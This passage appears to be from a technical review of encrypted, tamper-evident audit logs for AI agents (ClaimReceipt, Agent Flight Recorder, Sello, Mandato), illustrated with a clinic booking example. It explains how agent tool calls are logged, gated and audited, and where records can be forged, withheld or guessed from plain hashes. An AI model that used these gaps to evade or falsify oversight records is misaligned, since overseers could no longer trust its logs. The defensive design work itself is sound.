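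Keys to single entries are useful only if the investigator knows which entries to read. *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) describes an encrypted log that can be searched by keyword. The server encrypts each entry with a random key, then encrypts copies of that key under keywords such as "user: Alice Smith". A separate escrow agent holds a master secret from which it can make a search key for any one keyword. An investigator with that search key can find and read every entry with the keyword, but no others.

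With a search key for "patient: 00482913", someone investigating the unrequested oncology appointment could find every booking for that patient. If the log held only commitments, the clinic would first have to work out which commitments to open. Other log readers couldn't identify the department by testing all twelve possibilities, because the encrypted copies reveal nothing about their keywords.

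In the prototype by Waters and colleagues, testing one entry took 81 milliseconds on a 2.8 GHz processor, so searching a million entries would have taken more than 22 hours. Current computers would be faster, but the search would still find only keywords that the server extracted in advance.

Without a time limit, a search key for a patient number would also open that patient's future bookings. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (2004) lets the log's owner grant search rights for a limited period. In pseudonym schemes of the same era, each suspicious event gave analysts one piece of the secret needed to identify a person, and they could learn the name only when they had enough pieces.

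### Checking a claim while the evidence stays hidden

An auditor who sees only part of a log still has to judge whether the operator's claims are true. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies this problem in a simulation where AI agents buy and sell hotel stays. Each simulated buyer's private profile sets how much that buyer values each feature of a room. If the platform reports that a rule for seller agents left buyers better off, an auditor needs the profiles to check the claim, but the sellers must not see them.

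Zhu and Chang reject a bare hash for such data because what a buyer would pay is a low-entropy value, like the clinic's department. They use a commitment instead:

```
commitment = HMAC-SHA256, with key n, of (label, length of x, x)
```

Here x is the private data in canonical JSON, and n is a nonce, made of 32 secret random bytes. The platform generates a new nonce for each commitment, so a leaked nonce exposes only one profile.

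The platform then writes two documents for each transaction. A public receipt holds the commitment, the outcome and calculated results such as the seller's profit. An encrypted file that only the auditor's key can open holds the profile, the nonce and the full record of the offers. The auditor uses the profile and nonce to recompute the commitment, checks that it matches the one on the receipt, and then recalculates the results.

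The receipt undoes some of this protection by disclosing the buyer's surplus, which is the difference between the most the buyer would have paid and the actual price. If a room sold for £180 and the receipt shows a surplus of £40, the seller can work out that the buyer would have paid up to £220, which the commitment was supposed to hide. A real marketplace would have to put the surplus in the encrypted file too. The clinic could make the same mistake by hiding the department behind a commitment and then logging a fee that only oncology charges.

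Zhu and Chang ran their checking software on 1,392 records from an earlier study. It reproduced every transaction's results exactly. For the 792 records from experiments with language models, it started from the recorded offers, because a model may not produce the same text twice. Its output also matched all five verdicts that the researchers had reached by hand. The records used fixed test values as nonces, so this test covered the calculations but not the secrecy.

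They also analyzed which of 12 claims an auditor could settle with different kinds of evidence. Eight claims were about single transactions and four about the experiment as a whole, such as whether the groups differed only in the intended way. Evidence doesn't settle a claim if the same evidence could exist whether the claim is true or false.

| What the auditor has | Claims the auditor can settle |
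|---|---|
| Final figures | 0 of 12 |
| A transcript and the final figures | 0 of 12 |
| A generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| The opened receipt for each transaction | 6 of 12 |
| All of ClaimReceipt's evidence | 12 of 12 |

The format's score of 12 out of 12 is unsurprising, because its designers chose the claims and then built the format to cover them. The readable transcript's score of zero is more informative. The transcript left out the buyers' private values and the rules for scoring an outcome, so even an auditor who read every word could not check the results. Similarly, decrypting the clinic's arguments would not show whether a booking had the required referral if no field recorded one.

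A second test used fresh random nonces in 30 new transactions. Before any of them ran, the platform signed a list of all 30 and obtained an outside timestamp for it. Zhu and Chang then withheld evidence in two ways:

- **One missing receipt.** When they removed the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the software compared them with the signed list and reported that it could not confirm the set was complete.
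- **No private evidence.** When they withheld every profile and nonce, the software could still confirm that all 30 receipts were there and that both groups had followed the same protocol. It reported all six economic claims as inconclusive, as the researchers had predicted in writing. The seller's profit was readable on each receipt, but the software would not accept a figure that it couldn't recalculate.

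An operator that refuses to open its evidence can therefore block the audit but can't make an unsupported figure pass. Nobody at the clinic can sign a list of next week's bookings in advance, so the appointment system's records would have to replace it.

The receipts added 428 microseconds to each transaction, or 0.021% of the time the language model took. Each transaction used 9.9 kilobytes of storage, most of it for the encrypted file. The auditor's check took 734 microseconds.

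The prototype had separate keys for signing the list, signing the receipts and opening the evidence, but one operator held all of them. The test therefore shows that the software enforces the separation, but it doesn't show that separate organizations could run the system. Zhu and Chang leave authorization, retention and deletion to whoever deploys it. They also asked a language model to predict the software's verdicts from the written specification. The first attempt failed for technical reasons. In a later rerun the model got 3 of 11 right, which suggests that an outside auditor might misread the rules too.

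### One key for each event

*Agent Flight Recorder* splits each event into a payload and a record. The payload holds the full content, including the arguments, any human approval and the result. The software encrypts the payload and stores it separately. The record goes into the hash chain and holds the event's number, a hash of the payload and some readable details, such as the tool's name and the time.

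The operator keeps one master secret. The software uses it to calculate a key for each epoch, which is a batch of events, and uses the epoch key to calculate a key for each event:

```
master secret
├── key for epoch 1
│   ├── key for event 1
│   ├── key for event 2
│   └── ...
└── key for epoch 2
    └── ...
```

The operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand by handing over the keys to those three, which can't be used to calculate any other keys. The auditor decrypts each payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the record. The records of each epoch form a Merkle tree, and the software publishes a 32-byte value calculated from its root on a public blockchain. The auditor can follow the tree up to that value to confirm that the operator hasn't changed the record since the value was published.

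The design protects the other events only if the operator cooperates. A court that demanded an epoch key could read every event in that epoch, as the designers acknowledge. They suggest that future versions could prove a fact about an event without revealing its payload.

The researchers tested tampering and cost. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the last event. The hash chain and Merkle tree together detected them all. The researchers also created a second, internally consistent version of the log, which only the published values exposed.

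Publishing a value for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain, according to a projection from 100 test transactions. At one event per second, an attacker who took over the system could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of events without contradicting a published value.

None of the five tested configurations encrypted anything, so the measured time of about 48 microseconds per event leaves out the part of the design that protects privacy. Most of the events were synthetic, and only 38 came from real coding tasks.

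Encryption would also make *Agent Flight Recorder*'s labeled fields harder to search. In a planted incident, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the labeled fields returned only the correct one. But those fields are part of the payload, so once the software encrypts it, an investigator would have to decrypt every event to run the same search. A keyword scheme like the one from 2004 could restore the search, and the clinic could also leave the results of safety checks unencrypted.

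The bigger weakness is that the payload hash has no salt or key. A log reader who can guess the whole payload can confirm the guess without decrypting anything, even though the designers write that the chained records contain no sensitive content. A payload has more fields to guess than the clinic's four arguments, but a clinic administrator would know many of the values.

Schneier and Kelsey had avoided this by hashing the encrypted entry instead of the readable one. Adding a fresh secret nonce to each payload before hashing it, as ClaimReceipt does, would also work.

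### Having someone other than the agent write the record

An encrypted record can still be false if the agent or its operator wrote it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls should write the record, because it sees what the agent actually sent. Suppose that an outside company runs the clinic's appointment system. Under Figuera's protocol, called Sello, a booking would go like this:

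1. The clinic gives its agent an access token that contains the clinic's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so nobody can substitute another key.
2. The agent presents the token with its booking request.
3. The company checks the token, makes or refuses the booking, and writes a receipt with the time, the result and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the clinic's public key, signs it with its own private key and publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
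5. The clinic later looks up its token's hash in the log, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The agent has neither the company's signing key nor the clinic's decryption key, so it can't forge a receipt or read one. Someone who steals the company's signing key could write any date inside a receipt, so in that case the clinic relies on the time the public log accepted the receipt.

The receipt contains plain hashes, but they are encrypted so that only the clinic can read them, and readers of the public log can't test guesses against them. The receipt can confirm a booking that the clinic still has on file, but the clinic can't recover the booking from it if the record is lost.

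In Figuera's test on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the input's length. The test used a simulated log inside the same program, so it excluded network delays. It also excluded the lookup in step 5. The public log that Figuera chose as a reference may not support that lookup without extra software.

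Figuera acknowledges that an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and that a service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false one. A log operator could also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. No services had adopted the protocol, and Figuera sees no reason yet for them to do so. Regulators could change that by requiring receipts, and payment systems could make them a condition of settlement.

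Some details of each receipt remain public, including which service signed it and the hash of the token. If patients used their own agents to contact a participating oncology clinic, anyone could count how many times each token had been used there. Anyone who knew whose token it was could identify that person as a patient without decrypting anything.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) instead places the recorder between the agent and its tools. The organization uses a key it holds to sign a mandate that lists which tools the agent may use, with which arguments and until when. A proxy program compares each tool call with the mandate and then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. The proxy writes every decision to a hash chain and regularly obtains an outside timestamp for the chain.

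The proxy reads the arguments when it makes its decision but doesn't have to store them. Racioppi's log replaces sensitive arguments with commitments that the organization can open later. Because the log also records the result of each check, an auditor who trusts the proxy could see that a booking met the referral rule without learning who the patient was.

Racioppi calls them hash commitments but doesn't specify a salt, a nonce or a place to keep the openings, so a developer could follow the description and store plain hashes. The results of the checks can also reveal a hidden argument. If a mandate allows bookings only in oncology, anyone who knows the mandate can tell that every permitted booking in the log is for oncology, even if the commitment hides the word.

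*Mandato* reports no test results because the system is still under construction, but Racioppi does set targets. For example, the proxy should add no more than 5% of a typical tool's running time in 95% of automatically approved calls, and the log should miss no calls even when parts of the system crash. None of the planned tests would check whether the commitments hide the arguments.

### Erasing a record by destroying its key

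If the clinic encrypts a patient's details with a key that it uses for nothing else, it can erase them by destroying every copy of the key. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hash chain still verifies, but nobody can read the text. This also makes the details unreadable in old backups and copies at storage companies, which the clinic might not be able to find or edit.

The method fails if anyone can calculate the key again. *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that destroying an event key achieves nothing while its epoch key survives, and tells operators to destroy or replace the epoch key. But anyone with the master secret and the epoch's number can recalculate the epoch key, so the operator would have to destroy the master secret as well. The operator would first have to encrypt every other event again under new keys to avoid losing the rest of the log.

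The other designs were not built for erasing one person's data either:

| Design | What the operator must destroy to erase one record | What could still confirm a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Kelsey's log | The trusted computer's first secret, which opens the whole log | Nothing in the log |
| Waters and colleagues' log | Every copy of the entry, or the master secret, which opens the whole log | Nothing in the log |
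| ClaimReceipt | Every copy of the encrypted file, or the auditor's key, which opens all the files | Published results, such as the buyer's surplus |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | The event key, the epoch key and the master secret | The plain hash of the payload |
| Figuera's Sello | The owner's private key, which opens every receipt | Nothing in the public log |

The clinic would do better to use a separate random key for each patient, unrelated to any master secret. It could then erase one patient's details from every booking by destroying that patient's key, without affecting anyone else's details. Farley's draft format allows something similar for salts. The clinic would have to keep the keys apart from the log and its backups, because restoring a backup that contained both the log and the keys would undo the erasure.

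Destroying the key also fails to protect the details if a plain hash of them survives, because the clinic could still match the hash to a patient. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes keeping the content in the organization's own storage and publishing only hashes or other commitments on a blockchain, individually or in batches. Nobody can delete a value from a public blockchain, so if it held a plain hash of a single predictable booking, the booking would always be open to guessing. Publishing only the Merkle root of a batch is much safer if the hashes beneath it stay private.

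An auditor who has already decrypted a booking may have kept a copy, and destroying the key does not erase it. *Agent Flight Recorder* presents key destruction as a practical tool and does not claim that it satisfies the GDPR. According to the paper, compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how much the readable details reveal.

### Whether encryption only postpones the problem

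A clinic that encrypts its log has arguably not minimized anything, because it still has the note about the scan and the daughter. A thief who gets the key, or a court that demands it, can read the note years later. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields, limiting access by purpose and managing retention, but they say logs shared between several agents and organizations still need more detailed rules.

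The objection is right about content that no investigator will need, which the clinic should leave out of the log. It is weaker for the patient number and the department. Plain hashes also retain those fields for anyone who can guess the values, and the clinic can't control who guesses or detect it. Encryption at least requires a reader to get a key from someone.

The clinic can limit access by releasing only the key to one booking, or a search key for one patient. Some checks may not require an outsider to read anything. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes SealCall, in which an outside service scores an agent's encrypted tool calls for risk before they run. The user's side keeps the key and reads the score. SealCall does not keep a log, and it still needs to be made more sensitive to changes in the agent's permissions.

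**Dividing access.** The clinic can split a decryption key among, for example, its privacy officer, its manager and an outside lawyer, so that any two of them must agree before anyone reads a booking. If one share is lost, the other two can still decrypt the log. This suits designs with public-key encryption, such as ClaimReceipt, because the logging software needs only the public key and the private key can stay divided and offline. *Agent Flight Recorder*'s software needs at least the current epoch key to write an entry, so someone who takes over the machine could read that epoch's events.

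Brömme warns that when a signing key is divided, several shares may still be in the same compromised environment. The same risk applies to decryption keys. If one administrator controls the servers that hold the clinic's three shares, splitting the key protects patients from other people but not from that administrator. None of the 2026 prototypes tested keys held by independent organizations.

**Recording access.** Investigators must ask for keys, so the keyholder can record who asked, for which bookings and why. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the request lists the entries the investigator wants to read. The record doesn't cover what happens after the keyholder releases a key, so the clinic would not know if an auditor read the same booking ten times or showed it to a colleague.

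**Ending access.** The clinic can end access without editing the log by destroying keys on a schedule, for example a year after each booking. It would have to choose the date carefully, because Anthropic found one of its incidents only when it looked at a transcript more than six months old. The auditors would also have to agree to delete whatever they had already decrypted, which encryption can't enforce.
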